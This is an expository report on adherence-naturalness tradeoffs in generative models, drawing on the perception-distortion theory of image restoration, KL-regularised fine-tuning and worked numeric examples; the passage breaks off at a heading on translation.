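# Are tradeoffs between following instructions and producing natural output fundamental?

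## What do instruction adherence, naturalness and a fundamental tradeoff mean?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, text, sound or other data resembling the examples it was trained on. Most people use such models by typing an instruction, such as a request for a picture or a few paragraphs. Developers can make a model follow instructions more closely by training it further or by steering it while it produces an output, but both methods often make the output look less like a real photograph or something a person wrote. In image restoration, mathematicians have proved that a related conflict, between accuracy and realism, applies to every possible method. Whether the conflict between following an instruction and looking natural is equally strict depends a good deal on what "following", "natural" and "fundamental" mean.

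A small invented case helps to fix the terms. A user asks an image model for a photograph of a rainy street at night, with a shop sign that reads BAKERY. The model produces convincing streets, with wet asphalt and headlights and people under umbrellas, but the sign usually comes out as BAKFRY or worse. So the developers train the model further, on spelling. Now nearly every sign is correct, and the street is gone: most of the pictures show large flat letters on a plain wall. (The case and its numbers are made up, though *GDRO* (2026) shows real image models drifting this way when a text-reading program supplies the score.)

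### A model is a distribution

An image model given the same prompt twice produces two different pictures. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, explains why this is the right behaviour. Many images fit the request "a dog", some better than others, with no single best one, so it makes sense to model a probability distribution over images. Generating an image means drawing a sample from that distribution. A prompt such as "a rainy street with a bakery sign" makes the distribution conditional, so the model draws from images that match the prompt. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution over sequences of text, given the user's query.

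Many current image models generate images by diffusion. They start from random noise and refine it over a few dozen steps. At each step, a neural network takes the noisy image and the prompt, estimates the clean image, and removes a little of the noise. Different starting noise leads to a different image.

Suppose every output for the bakery prompt is one of three kinds. The base model (the model before any further training or steering) produces a correct sign in a full street 20% of the time, a garbled sign in a full street 75% of the time, and a correct sign on a plain wall 5% of the time. Call this distribution $p$ and the distribution after further training $q$.

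The further training usually aims to increase a reward, a numerical score for outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic recipe in which developers first train a model that can respond to requests. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score. Finally, the first model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can also come from a fixed rule. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives one for lettering, in which a text-reading program transcribes the picture. The edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the transcription into the requested text, and the score is one minus the edit distance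 divided by the length of the text. BAKFRY has one wrong letter out of six, so it scores about 0.83.

What this does to the distribution is simple to state. It moves probability from low-scoring outputs to high-scoring ones. And if the reward is the only goal, nothing stops the movement. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimum then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie, and that this holds even for a reward that captures human preferences perfectly. In the bakery case it could mean one enormous, perfectly legible BAKERY, over and over. The common remedy is to subtract a penalty for leaving the base model, so that training maximises

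$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $r$ is the reward, KL measures how far $q$ has moved from $p$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving.

### Adherence and naturalness

Adherence is how well an output does what the instruction asks, as measured by a stated score or by the share of outputs that comply. The measure needs to be stated because the same pictures can fairly be given very different numbers. The base model puts the correct word on 25% of its signs, but if all its garbled signs are only one letter off and the text-reading program makes no mistakes, its average score under the edit-distance rule is 0.875. A method that looks like a huge improvement on the first scale will therefore look like a modest one on the second.

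Naturalness is how close the distribution of a system's outputs is to a reference distribution. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) defines the perceptual quality of restored images this way, with natural images as the reference. The reference could also be real photographs, human text or the base model's own outputs, and the choice can determine whether a change makes the output more or less natural. Real photographs of bakeries almost never show a sign that reads BAKFRY, so a base model that produces such signs is already unnatural relative to them, and better spelling by itself brings it closer. If the reference is the base model's own outputs, any change counts as a loss of naturalness, even correcting a spelling mistake. Fine-tuning commonly uses the base model as the reference, partly because its probabilities are available for computation, and the numbers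 below do the same.

Naturalness in this sense is a property of a set of outputs. It is easily confused with per-output realism, which is how plausible a single output looks. A model that returned the same excellent street photograph to every user would have perfect per-output realism but very poor naturalness, and nobody who saw only one picture could tell. Published "realism" scores often measure per-output realism. For instance, *Trade-offs in Image Generation* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to rate images one at a time for their similarity to the real world, and separately for whether the objects, relations and style match the prompt.

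A divergence measures how different two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal. Three divergences come up often.

KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the expected log-ratio of two probabilities,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right],$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the tuned model now produces the three kinds of picture (correct sign in a street, garbled sign in a street, correct sign on a wall) with probabilities 15%, 5% and 80%. Its divergence from the base model is

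$$0.15\log\tfrac{0.15}{0.20} + 0.05\log\tfrac{0.05}{0.75} + 0.80\log\tfrac{0.80}{0.05} \approx 2.04 \text{ nats.}$$

Nearly all of that comes from the last term, because plain walls have become sixteen times as common, and KL divergence is large when outputs that are rare under $p$ become frequent under $q$. If $q$ produces something that $p$ never does, the divergence is infinite.

Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Here the event is "plain wall", at 80% against 5%, so the total variation is 0.75. Blau and Michaeli use the fact that total variation determines how often an ideal judge can tell which source a picture came from. If the picture is equally likely to come from either source, the judge is right with probability ½ + ½ × 0.75, or 87.5%. At a total variation of zero, the judge can do no better than guess at random.

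Neither quantity is practical to compute against real photographs, whose probabilities nobody knows. Researchers therefore often report FID, the Fréchet inception distance, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They ran real and generated images through Inception, an image-recognition network, and took the numbers in one of its late layers as features of each image. FID compares the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of those features in the generated set with the mean $m_w$ and covariance $C_w$ in the real set:

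$$\lVert m - m_w\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID means the two sets of images are closer by this measure. For example, if the only feature were the amount of background detail, it might have mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in real street photographs, and mean 4 and standard deviation 1 in the tuned model's pictures. The FID would then be (10 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 37. Two sets with the same mean and covariance get zero even if they differ in other ways, so FID is strictly a divergence only between the Gaussian summaries of the features. Researchers dispute how well those summaries track what people see.

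### The plane and its frontier

We can plot each system as a point, with adherence on the horizontal axis and naturalness on the vertical axis. A higher point means a smaller divergence from the reference. The base model is at the top left because it is perfectly natural by definition but correct a quarter of the time. The tuned model is far to the right and far down. The goal is a system in the top right corner.

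Two more systems belong on the plane, and neither involves any training. The first samples pictures from the base model, discards any with a garbled sign, and samples again. The second does the same but lets through enough pictures with garbled signs to make up 5% of what users see.

| System | Correct sign, street | Garbled sign, street | Correct sign, wall | Adherence | KL from base (nats) | Total variation from base |
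|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 75% | 5% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned model | 15% | 5% | 80% | 95% | 2.04 | 0.75 |
| Base model, most garbled signs discarded | 76% | 5% | 19% | 95% | 1.13 | 0.70 |
| Base model, all garbled signs discarded | 80% | 0% | 20% | 100% | 1.39 | 0.75 |

Blau and Michaeli say that one algorithm dominates another if it is better on both measures, which in their case are naturalness and the error of a restored image. Discarding every garbled sign dominates the tuned model on adherence and naturalness, with adherence of 100% against 95% and a KL divergence of 1.39 nats against 2.04. Correct spelling therefore doesn't require giving up a natural street scene, or at least requires a much smaller loss of naturalness than a developer who had seen only the base and tuned models might have concluded.

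The frontier is the set of best attainable pairs, the points that no method can pass under the stated conditions. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, write it as the largest gain in adherence that any distribution can achieve within a budget $B$ of divergence from the model's ordinary output for the prompt. With $s$ for the adherence score, that is

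$$A^*(B) = \sup_{q:\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\,\le\,B} \left(\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \mathbb{E}_p[s]\right).$$

Both discarding schemes lie on the frontier for the bakery prompt because they change only how often the sign is correct. Among the correct pictures, the ratio of streets to walls stays at four to one, as in the base model. The tuned model also replaces streets with walls, which the instruction does not require. This replacement accounts for 0.91 of its 2.04 nats, and the other 1.13 are the minimum needed to reach 95%.

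A system that far inside the frontier can improve on both axes at once. A better training method might raise the tuned model's adherence and also bring back the street. A gain on one axis requires a loss on the other only at the frontier. So a training run in which adherence rises while naturalness falls is weak evidence of a real limit, since it shows the path that one method took. Plotting many systems and finding that the best ones form a downward curve doesn't settle much either. Blau and Michaeli call a system admissible within a group if no other member of the group dominates it, and all the admissible systems in a group may still fall well short of what is possible.

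The frontier may also reach the corner, where adherence and naturalness are both perfect. If the reference is a set of real photographs of rainy streets with bakery signs, a perfect imitation of them has both correct signs and zero divergence. In that case there is no tradeoff to explain, because models that fall short just haven't reached the corner yet.

The frontier also depends on the choice of divergence. At 95% adherence, the tuned model's total variation is only 0.05 above the lowest possible, because total variation measures how much probability has moved, regardless of whether it moved to something rare. For the same pictures, the tuned model's KL divergence is almost twice the minimum.

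### Three senses of "fundamental"

When someone calls a tradeoff fundamental, the claim can have any of three strengths.

(a) No method can avoid the tradeoff, because the task and the reference distribution determine it. A better network or a larger training set won't help. Blau and Michaeli's theorem about restoration is this strong, since it covers every algorithm that has only the degraded image as input. The bakery prompt is another example. Suppose the reference is all street photographs, and one in ten thousand includes a sign reading BAKERY. Any system that always includes the sign gives probability 1 to something with probability 0.0001 under the reference, so its total variation distance from the reference is at least 0.9999. All street photographs are often the wrong reference for this request, though. Even a result that holds for every model can depend heavily on the choice of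 reference.

(b) No method can avoid the tradeoff for this base model, this reward and this input. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explicitly use "fundamental limit" in this sense, for a limit that holds for every algorithm once the reward and the base model are fixed. The frontier that Metzer and colleagues define is also a property of one given model. In the bakery case, a developer who has to use that base model can't avoid the 1.13 nats of divergence. But if the base model already spells 90% of its signs correctly, the minimum divergence needed to reach 95% drops to about 0.02 nats.

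Changing the reward can help in the same way. Suppose the text-reading program misreads small slanted lettering, so that a correct sign in a street scores slightly lower than a correct sign on a wall. Then getting the highest average score for a given divergence requires producing more images with signs on walls, and no algorithm can avoid this under the same reward. Adding a check for the street to the reward may remove that requirement.

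(c) Present algorithms face the tradeoff, but better ones would not. The 0.91 nats that the tuned model uses on walls fall in this category if the reward measures only spelling. Calling such a tradeoff fundamental is a stretch, though an understandable one when every available system shows the same pattern. To find out whether better algorithms would avoid it, one can compute the frontier, or at least find one system that dominates the rest.

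A single observed loss can include (a), (b) and (c), and the tuned model's loss of 2.04 nats includes two of them. The rest of this report sorts the losses that researchers have measured in real image and language models, whole or in parts, into these three categories.

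## Why can the most accurate image restoration not look fully natural?

Image restoration means estimating a photograph from a damaged copy, such as one that is noisy, blurred or missing most of its pixels. Unlike a request for a picture of a dog, this task has a single right answer, the original photograph. If the damage is reversible, an algorithm can recover that photograph and score perfectly on both accuracy and naturalness. Usually the damage isn't reversible, because many different photographs could have led to the same damaged copy, and the algorithm has to guess among them. Blau and Michaeli proved that the most accurate guesses, taken as a set, then tend to differ from natural photographs, and that near the limit of what is achievable, any algorithm can improve accuracy or naturalness only by making the other worse.

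### The restoration problem

Call the original $X$, a random draw from the distribution $p_X$ of natural images. The damage turns $X$ into $Y$ according to some conditional distribution $p_{Y|X}$. An estimator (any restoration algorithm) takes $Y$ and returns $\hat X$ according to its own distribution $p_{\hat X|Y}$, which may or may not involve chance. The estimator has no clue to the original except $Y$, so $\hat X$ and $X$ are independent given $Y$. Most of the proofs below lean on that assumption. (Compression is a different problem, because the encoder sees the original. The corresponding limit there is a rate-distortion-perception function, with file size as a third quantity.)

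Blau and Michaeli measure an estimator in two ways. The distortion, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]$, is the average error, where $\Delta$ is never negative and is zero when the two images match. The perception index, $d(p_X, p_{\hat X})$, is the divergence between the distributions of natural images and the estimator's outputs, so a lower index means more natural output. If $d$ is total variation, the ideal judge described earlier is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat X})$. The judge knows what natural images look like in general but never sees the original. An algorithm that ignores $Y$ and returns a random photograph therefore has a perfect perception index but very high distortion.

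### An example with three values

Blau and Michaeli's smallest example replaces the image with a single number, $X$, which is −1, 0 or 1. $Y$ is $X$ plus noise from a standard normal distribution. The example doesn't fix the probabilities of the three values, so we use 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 here.

Suppose the aim is to be right as often as possible, so that $\Delta$ is 0 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one. The best estimator then picks the most probable value given $Y$. The probability of 0 is highest when $Y = 0$, but even there 0 is less probable than −1 or 1, because its weight is 0.2 and theirs are each $0.4\,e^{-1/2} \approx 0.243$. So the best estimator never guesses 0. It guesses 1 when $Y$ is positive and −1 when $Y$ is negative, and it is right 67% of the time.

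Half of its guesses are −1 and half are 1, which puts the total variation from $p_X$ at

$$\tfrac12\left(|0.4-0.5| + |0.2-0| + |0.4-0.5|\right) = 0.2,$$

and the ideal judge is right 60% of the time. The judge's method is to call every 0 genuine and everything else a restoration. Note that each guess, by itself, is a perfectly good value of $X$. Per-output realism is flawless, and the zeros are missing.

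Putting the zeros back makes the guesses less accurate. The most accurate way to do it is to guess 0 whenever $Y$ is within about 0.37 of zero, which happens 20% of the time. The guesses then have exactly the right frequencies, but only 65% of them are correct. No algorithm can match the natural frequencies and still be correct 67% of the time.

Blau and Michaeli saw the same thing with images. They built a collection of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blank images, added noise, and picked the most probable original for each noisy image. Blanks make up one eleventh of the collection, but because they are all identical, the blank image is 5,400 times as probable as any single digit image. The more noise they added, the more of the restorations came out blank.

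Squared error, which is the usual measure in image restoration, leads to a different failure. The estimator that minimises it is the posterior mean, $X^* = \mathbb{E}[X|Y]$, the average of all the possible originals weighted by their probability given $Y$. In the three-value example, if $Y$ is 1 the posterior mean is about 0.60, which is never the value of $X$. In fact the posterior mean hits −1, 0 or 1 with probability zero, so the judge can catch it every time. For images, the average of many sharp photographs that differ in their details is a blurry photograph. Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, explain part of the blur with the law of total variance:

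$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}(X^*) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X|Y)].$$

The last term is positive whenever $Y$ does not fully determine $X$. The posterior mean therefore varies less than real images do, so it has low contrast and missing texture.

### Would a better measure of error help?

Minimising squared error gives blurry pictures, so researchers commonly blamed the error measure and thought that minimising a more perceptual one might give natural pictures. This can work for a particular task. Suppose $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and a noisy channel flips it 10% of the time. The best guess of $X$ is the channel's output. That guess is wrong 10% of the time, but half of the guesses are 0 and half are 1, which is exactly the natural distribution of $X$.

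This match is fragile, though. If 1 becomes a little more common, at 60%, the best guess is still whatever came through, but a 1 now comes through 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time, so the guesses no longer match the original frequencies.

Theorem 1 of Blau and Michaeli generalises this. It assumes that the damage is non-invertible, meaning that some damaged images that actually occur could have come from a range of originals, and that only one estimator minimises the distortion. Under those conditions, even if minimising $\Delta$ happens to give $p_{\hat X} = p_X$, an arbitrarily small change in the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ can break the equality.

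The proof starts from the fact that the best output for a given $y$ depends only on the posterior (the distribution of originals given that $y$), not on how often $y$ occurs. If we change how often each $y$ occurs but keep every posterior the same, the best estimator stays the same, while $p_X$ and $p_{\hat X}$ both change. The two can stay equal under every such change only if the estimator's outputs for each $y$ follow the posterior exactly, which means that the estimator picks at random among many possible originals. An estimator that minimises distortion can do this only if those outputs tie for the lowest expected error. But if they tie, a rule that picks from only some of them does just as well, so the minimiser can't be unique.

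Theorem 2 covers ties, where more than one estimator minimises the distortion. Ties can arise, for example, when $\Delta$ compares features that a neural network computes from the two images, because different images can have the same features. At least one of the tied estimators has $p_{\hat X} \neq p_X$, because the tied outputs can be assigned in two ways that give different overall distributions, and at most one of these can equal $p_X$.

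Theorem 1 rules out a measure with a unique minimiser that keeps restorations natural across noise levels and tasks, which is more or less what people were looking for. But it doesn't show that a given measure fails on a given task, or that the failure is large. In the 60% channel, the total variation is 0.02 and the ideal judge is right 51% of the time, a difference nobody would notice. Theorem 2 leaves open that some other estimator among the tied ones is perfectly natural, in which case a developer could choose it without losing accuracy.

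### The perception-distortion function

The perception-distortion function is the best naturalness that any estimator can reach without exceeding a given distortion:

$$P(D) = \min\,\{\, d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) : \hat X \text{ has distortion at most } D \,\}.$$

$P(D)$ is the frontier for restoration, with accuracy in place of adherence to instructions. By Theorem 3, it never rises as $D$ grows, and it is convex if the divergence is convex in its second argument, as KL divergence and total variation are. Both properties hold for any distortion measure $\Delta$.

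Monotonicity holds because allowing more distortion keeps every estimator that was already allowed and may add others, so the minimum can't get worse. For convexity, suppose we take two estimators on the curve and, for each damaged image, toss a weighted coin to choose between them. The average distortion of this mixture is the weighted average of the two distortions. Its output distribution is the same mixture of the two output distributions, and for a convex divergence this mixture is no farther from $p_X$ than the weighted average of the two distances. So the curve can't rise above the straight line between any two of its points.

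Theorem 3 doesn't establish a conflict by itself, because a flat line is also convex and never rises. But the curve must also reach zero at some level of distortion, because an estimator can ignore $Y$ and return random natural images. A convex curve that never rises can't level off and then fall again. So if every estimator with the minimum distortion is unnatural, the curve falls strictly from there until it reaches zero, and along that stretch any gain in accuracy reduces how natural the output can be. If one of those estimators is natural, the curve is zero throughout and there is no conflict.

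The posterior mean is the only estimator that minimises squared error. By the law of total variance, it has less variance than $X$ whenever the damaged image leaves $X$ uncertain, so its distribution can't be $p_X$. Therefore, when the damage destroys information, no restoration can both minimise squared error and match the distribution of natural images.

With other measures, the tradeoff can vanish. *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics* (Freirich, Weinberger and Meir, 2024) derives the exact curve when $X$ and $Y$ each take finitely many values. An estimator is then a table of probabilities $q(\hat x|y)$. The average distortion is linear in the table's entries, and linear constraints can express the limit on total variation, so linear programming can find the best table. The curve always consists of straight segments. When $X$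 has only two values, there is an explicit formula, and in one of its cases the minimum distortion is the same at every level of naturalness. The channel with equal probabilities is an example, because its guesses are natural at the minimum error of 10%. For the 60% channel, the minimum error rises from 10% to about 11.4% as the allowed total variation falls from 0.02 to zero. To reach zero, the estimator guesses 1 about one time in twenty when it receives a 0.

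### The price of perfect naturalness

How much accuracy must an estimator give up to be perfectly natural? By Theorem 4, for squared error, never more than the minimum error over again. If $D_{\min}$ is the lowest possible error and $D_{\max}$ the lowest error of any perfectly natural estimator, then

$$D_{\max} \le 2 D_{\min}.$$

On the engineers' usual scale, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a factor of two is about 3 decibels.

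The proof uses posterior sampling, which means drawing $\hat X$ at random from the natural originals that are consistent with $Y$, each with its posterior probability. Averaged over all $Y$, these draws have the distribution $p_X$, so the estimator is perfectly natural. To find its error, note that given $Y$, the original and the restoration are two independent draws from the same distribution, with the same mean $X^*$. Since they are independent, their errors add:

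$$\mathbb{E}\|X-\hat X\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|X-X^*\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\hat X-X^*\|^2 = D_{\min} + D_{\min}.$$

This is only an upper bound on the price. A Gaussian example shows how loose it can be. Let $X$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $Y = X + N$, where the noise $N$ also has variance 1. Blau and Michaeli consider estimators of the form $\hat X = aY$. The squared error is $1 + 2a^2 - 2a$, and the perception index, as a KL divergence with the natural distribution first, is

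$$\mathrm{KL}(p_X\,\|\,p_{\hat X}) = \ln(a\sqrt2) + \frac{1}{4a^2} - \frac12 .$$

| Estimator | Squared error | Output variance | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\,Y$ (posterior mean) | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.153 |
| $0.571\,Y$ | 0.510 | 0.65 | 0.053 |
| $0.658\,Y$ | 0.550 | 0.87 | 0.005 |
| $Y/\sqrt2$ | 0.586 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Posterior sampling | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random draw, ignoring $Y$ | 2.000 | 1.00 | 0 |

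(With the natural distribution second, as in the earlier bakery figures, the posterior mean's divergence is 0.097 nats instead of 0.153.)

The convexity is visible in the first four rows. A 2% increase over the minimum error removes about two thirds of the divergence, while removing the last 0.005 nats takes an increase more than three times as large. An algorithm tuned for the lowest possible error could therefore produce much more natural output by accepting slightly more error.

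The posterior mean has half the variance that it should. Posterior sampling makes up the difference with fresh random noise, which has nothing to do with the original and so adds its full variance to the error. This raises the error to 1.000, which is 100% above the minimum. The estimator $Y/\sqrt2$ scales up the posterior mean instead, and its error is 0.586, which is 17% above the minimum. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) mentions averaging several posterior samples as a way to move toward lower error. In this example, an average of four samples has an error of 0.625 and a divergence of 0.065 nats, while $Y/\sqrt2$ has a lower error and no divergence.

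Blau and Michaeli's formula covers only linear estimators, so a nonlinear one might conceivably have done better than 0.586. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, showed that none does. They measured naturalness with the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Let $D^*$ be the minimum squared error and $P^*$ the distance between $p_X$ and the distribution of the posterior mean. For a permitted distance $P$ up to $P^*$, the lowest possible error is

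$$D(P) = D^* + (P^* - P)^2,$$

and beyond $P^*$ it stays at $D^*$. This holds whatever the distribution of the images. In the Gaussian example $P^*$ is the difference between standard deviations of 1 and 0.707, or 0.293, so perfect naturalness costs 0.293² = 0.086 on top of 0.5. The choice of divergence makes no difference at that end of the curve, because every divergence is zero for equal distributions.

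Their proof also constructs the best perfectly natural estimator, by computing the posterior mean and then moving its distribution onto $p_X$ with as little total movement as possible. Weighted averages of this estimator's output and the posterior mean give every point in between. Posterior sampling is the best perfectly natural estimator only in special cases, such as a picture whose left half is intact and whose right half is missing, where neither half gives any clue to the other.

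Posterior sampling can't be beaten on a stricter test of naturalness, in which the judge sees the damaged image next to the restoration. For any given $Y$, the estimator $Y/\sqrt2$ always returns the same number, whereas the originals behind that $Y$ vary, so this judge will catch it. Passing the test perfectly requires posterior sampling, meaning that the outputs for each $Y$ follow the posterior, and this exactly doubles the minimum mean squared error. *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) derives the whole tradeoff curve for this per-input test when the posterior is Gaussian. It also proves that a diffusion model can follow the curve if one scales down the random noise in its sampling steps. Which test is right depends on what the user sees, but FID applies the more lenient one, as Zilberstein and colleagues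 point out, so the published comparisons mostly do too.

### Where real algorithms fell

Blau and Michaeli tried to trace the curve with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones. They trained a denoiser for the handwritten digits to minimize the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the second network's estimate of the distance from real digits. As they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.3, the restored digits went from blurry and accurate to sharp and less accurate. One of these denoisers had the same error as the most-probable-original method but produced far more natural digits, so that method was well inside the frontier.

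They then compared 16 algorithms for super-resolution, which enlarges a small image, by a factor of four in each direction in this case, and fills in the missing detail. They measured distortion in six ways, including squared error and a distance between neural-network features, and measured naturalness with NIQE, an automatic score based on the statistics of natural images. In all six plots, the corner with low distortion and good naturalness was empty. Among algorithms far from that corner, the more accurate ones also tended to look better, but among those close to it, the more accurate ones looked worse. The algorithms with the best NIQE scores had nearly $\sqrt2$ times the lowest root-mean-square error, or nearly twice the lowest squared error, which is about the increase expected from posterior sampling.

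The plots fit the theorem well, but some of the empty corner might still have been achievable. NIQE also rates images one at a time, so it measures only how realistic each image is on its own.

In 2021, Freirich and colleagues found room to improve on existing super-resolution algorithms. They placed 12 of them on a similar plot, this time measuring naturalness by the mean and covariance of small image patches. They then averaged, pixel by pixel, the outputs of EDSR, the most accurate algorithm, and ESRGAN, one of the most natural. The averages lay closer to the estimated limit than the algorithms they had tested. One average had about the same error as a well-known GAN method (18.15 against 18.09) and scored better on naturalness. The limit is an estimate because they treated EDSR's output as the true posterior mean.

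In *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) followed the 2021 recipe directly, training one network to predict the posterior mean and another to move that prediction toward the distribution of real images. On 3,000 damaged portraits, their method had an FID of 37.5 and a PSNR of 26.4 decibels. DifFace, which had the next-best FID, had 38.4 and 24.8. Their method therefore had roughly 30% less squared error and looked slightly more natural by FID. To check that the recipe explained the improvement, they also trained posterior samplers with the same architecture and settings. In most tasks, their method had clearly lower error without looking worse. So part of the accuracy loss in earlier natural-looking restorations was avoidable, as the gap between 0.586 and 1.000 would suggest.

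Work since then has mostly focused on reaching different points on the curve without retraining. *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for the squared-error curve, using a single network with an adjustable setting that ranges from the posterior mean to the most natural output. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that adjusting this setting follows the optimal curve exactly for Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction. They have no such proof for photographs, but the measured curves have the expected shape in most tasks. When they restored pictures of animal faces with 90% of the pixels missing, moving from the posterior mean to the most natural output improved FID from 13.5 to 9.1 but lowered PSNR from 25.0 to 23.2 decibels, an increase in squared error of about half.

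## Do the restoration theorems apply to following an instruction?

The theorems of Blau and Michaeli are about recovering one particular photograph. Someone who asks for a picture of a dog would accept many different pictures, which removes most of the conflict. A system that answers the way people would answer is perfectly natural, and it follows the instruction exactly as well as people do. A tradeoff arises only when users want the system to follow instructions more closely than people do. Translation lies between the two tasks because the source text fixes the meaning but not the wording. Researchers have taken the theory furthest in translation.

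### No original to miss

In restoration, the error $\Delta(X,\hat X)$ compares the output with an original that the algorithm can't see. For an instruction $C$, the natural replacement is a score $s(C,\hat X)$ that depends only on the instruction and the output, so anyone who has both can compute it.

Suppose a system draws its answer at random from the answers that people would give to the same instruction. Its pairs of instruction and answer then have the same distribution as people's pairs, so

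$$\mathbb{E}[s(C,\hat X)] = \mathbb{E}[s(C,X)],$$

where $X$ is now a person's answer. The divergence from natural answers is zero, and the system complies as often as people do. In restoration, the same procedure is posterior sampling, which doubles the minimum squared error because the error compares two independent draws. Here there is only one draw, so there is nothing for it to disagree with.

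A restoration algorithm will often pick the wrong original when damage leaves many possibilities, but when an instruction allows many answers, all the good ones tie for the top score. Blau and Michaeli's Theorem 1 assumes a unique best estimator, so it doesn't cover this case. Theorem 2 allows ties, but it rules out perfect naturalness for only some of the top-scoring systems, such as one that sends everybody the same excellent dog. If people always comply with the instruction, a system that samples from their answers also gets the top score and is perfectly natural.

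The restoration theorems apply if the score compares the output with a single correct answer. Suppose a developer takes a photograph with a caption, gives an image model the caption, and measures the squared difference between the model's picture and the photograph. This is a restoration problem in which the caption is a very badly damaged copy of the photograph. The best-scoring picture is the average of all the photographs that fit the caption, which would be a blur. Few people would accept this score as a measure of instruction following, but a milder kind of single-answer scoring is common in translation.

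### Complying more often than people do

Suppose an editor asks for a summary of at most 100 words. People who get this request keep to the limit 90% of the time, and a base model does so 25% of the time. The outputs are otherwise alike, meaning that the model's short summaries have the same distribution as people's short ones, and its long summaries the same distribution as people's long ones. If a system keeps to the limit with probability $a$, its KL divergence from natural answers is

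$$a\ln\frac{a}{0.9} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{0.1}.$$

| Summaries within the limit | KL from natural answers (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (base model) | 1.19 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 90% (people) | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.105 | 0.10 |

Each increase in adherence from 25% to 90% also makes the output more natural, but increases beyond 90% make it less natural. A system that always keeps to the limit is about as far from people as one that does so 74% of the time, though both are hard to tell apart from people. An ideal judge who sees one summary can correctly say whether it came from a person or the system that always keeps to the limit 55% of the time.

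The editor would probably not count that 0.105 nats as a real loss, because people's overlong summaries are mistakes that nobody wants a machine to copy. If the reference includes only people's summaries that keep to the limit, the fully obedient system has zero divergence and the conflict disappears.

The loss of naturalness is harder to dismiss when instruction-following is scored by degree. People who write a sad poem on request produce poems of varying sadness, and a system that aims for the saddest possible poem every time will probably produce a caricature. The frontier that Metzer and colleagues define for image models uses a graded score, the logarithm of the ratio between an image's probability under the model with the prompt and its probability without it. Up to a constant, this is the log-probability that a classifier built from the model would assign to the prompt after seeing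 the image. A gain in the score therefore means that pictures of zebras become more clearly recognizable as zebras than the model's usual ones.

Metzer and colleagues prove that any gain over the model's ordinary output for the prompt requires departing from that output, and that the departure required per unit of gain keeps rising. But a model that ordinarily produces poor zebras could depart from its ordinary output while moving closer to real photographs.

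### When there is no conflict

If all natural answers to an instruction score equally, making some more common and others rarer can't raise the average score. Metzer and colleagues' proof that a higher average requires a larger departure from natural output assumes that scores vary. They vary because pictures fit a prompt to different degrees. If every finished image were either definitely a zebra or definitely not, their classifier would be certain about every zebra picture and give all of those pictures the same score, so there would be no tradeoff.

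(There is one catch. If the natural answers all get the same mediocre score, a system could still score higher with answers that no person would give. KL divergence makes this infinitely expensive, but total variation does not.)

There is also no conflict if the instruction allows only one output. A request for the first ten prime numbers has one correct answer, and people who know what a prime is will give it. This case corresponds to reversible damage in restoration.

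Pooling outputs across inputs can also remove the conflict, because the restoration theorems compare the overall distribution of outputs with that of natural images, not the outputs for each input. Suppose half of all requests for summaries set a 100-word limit and half set none. People stay within 100 words 90% of the time when asked and 50% of the time otherwise, so 70% of their summaries are that short. A system could obey every limit and write short summaries for 40% of the other requests, which would also make 70% of its summaries short. If its short summaries otherwise match people's short ones, and its long summaries match their long ones, the system obeys every limit and still counts as perfectly natural. A judge would have to see each request with its summary to detect a difference.

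### The extension to translation

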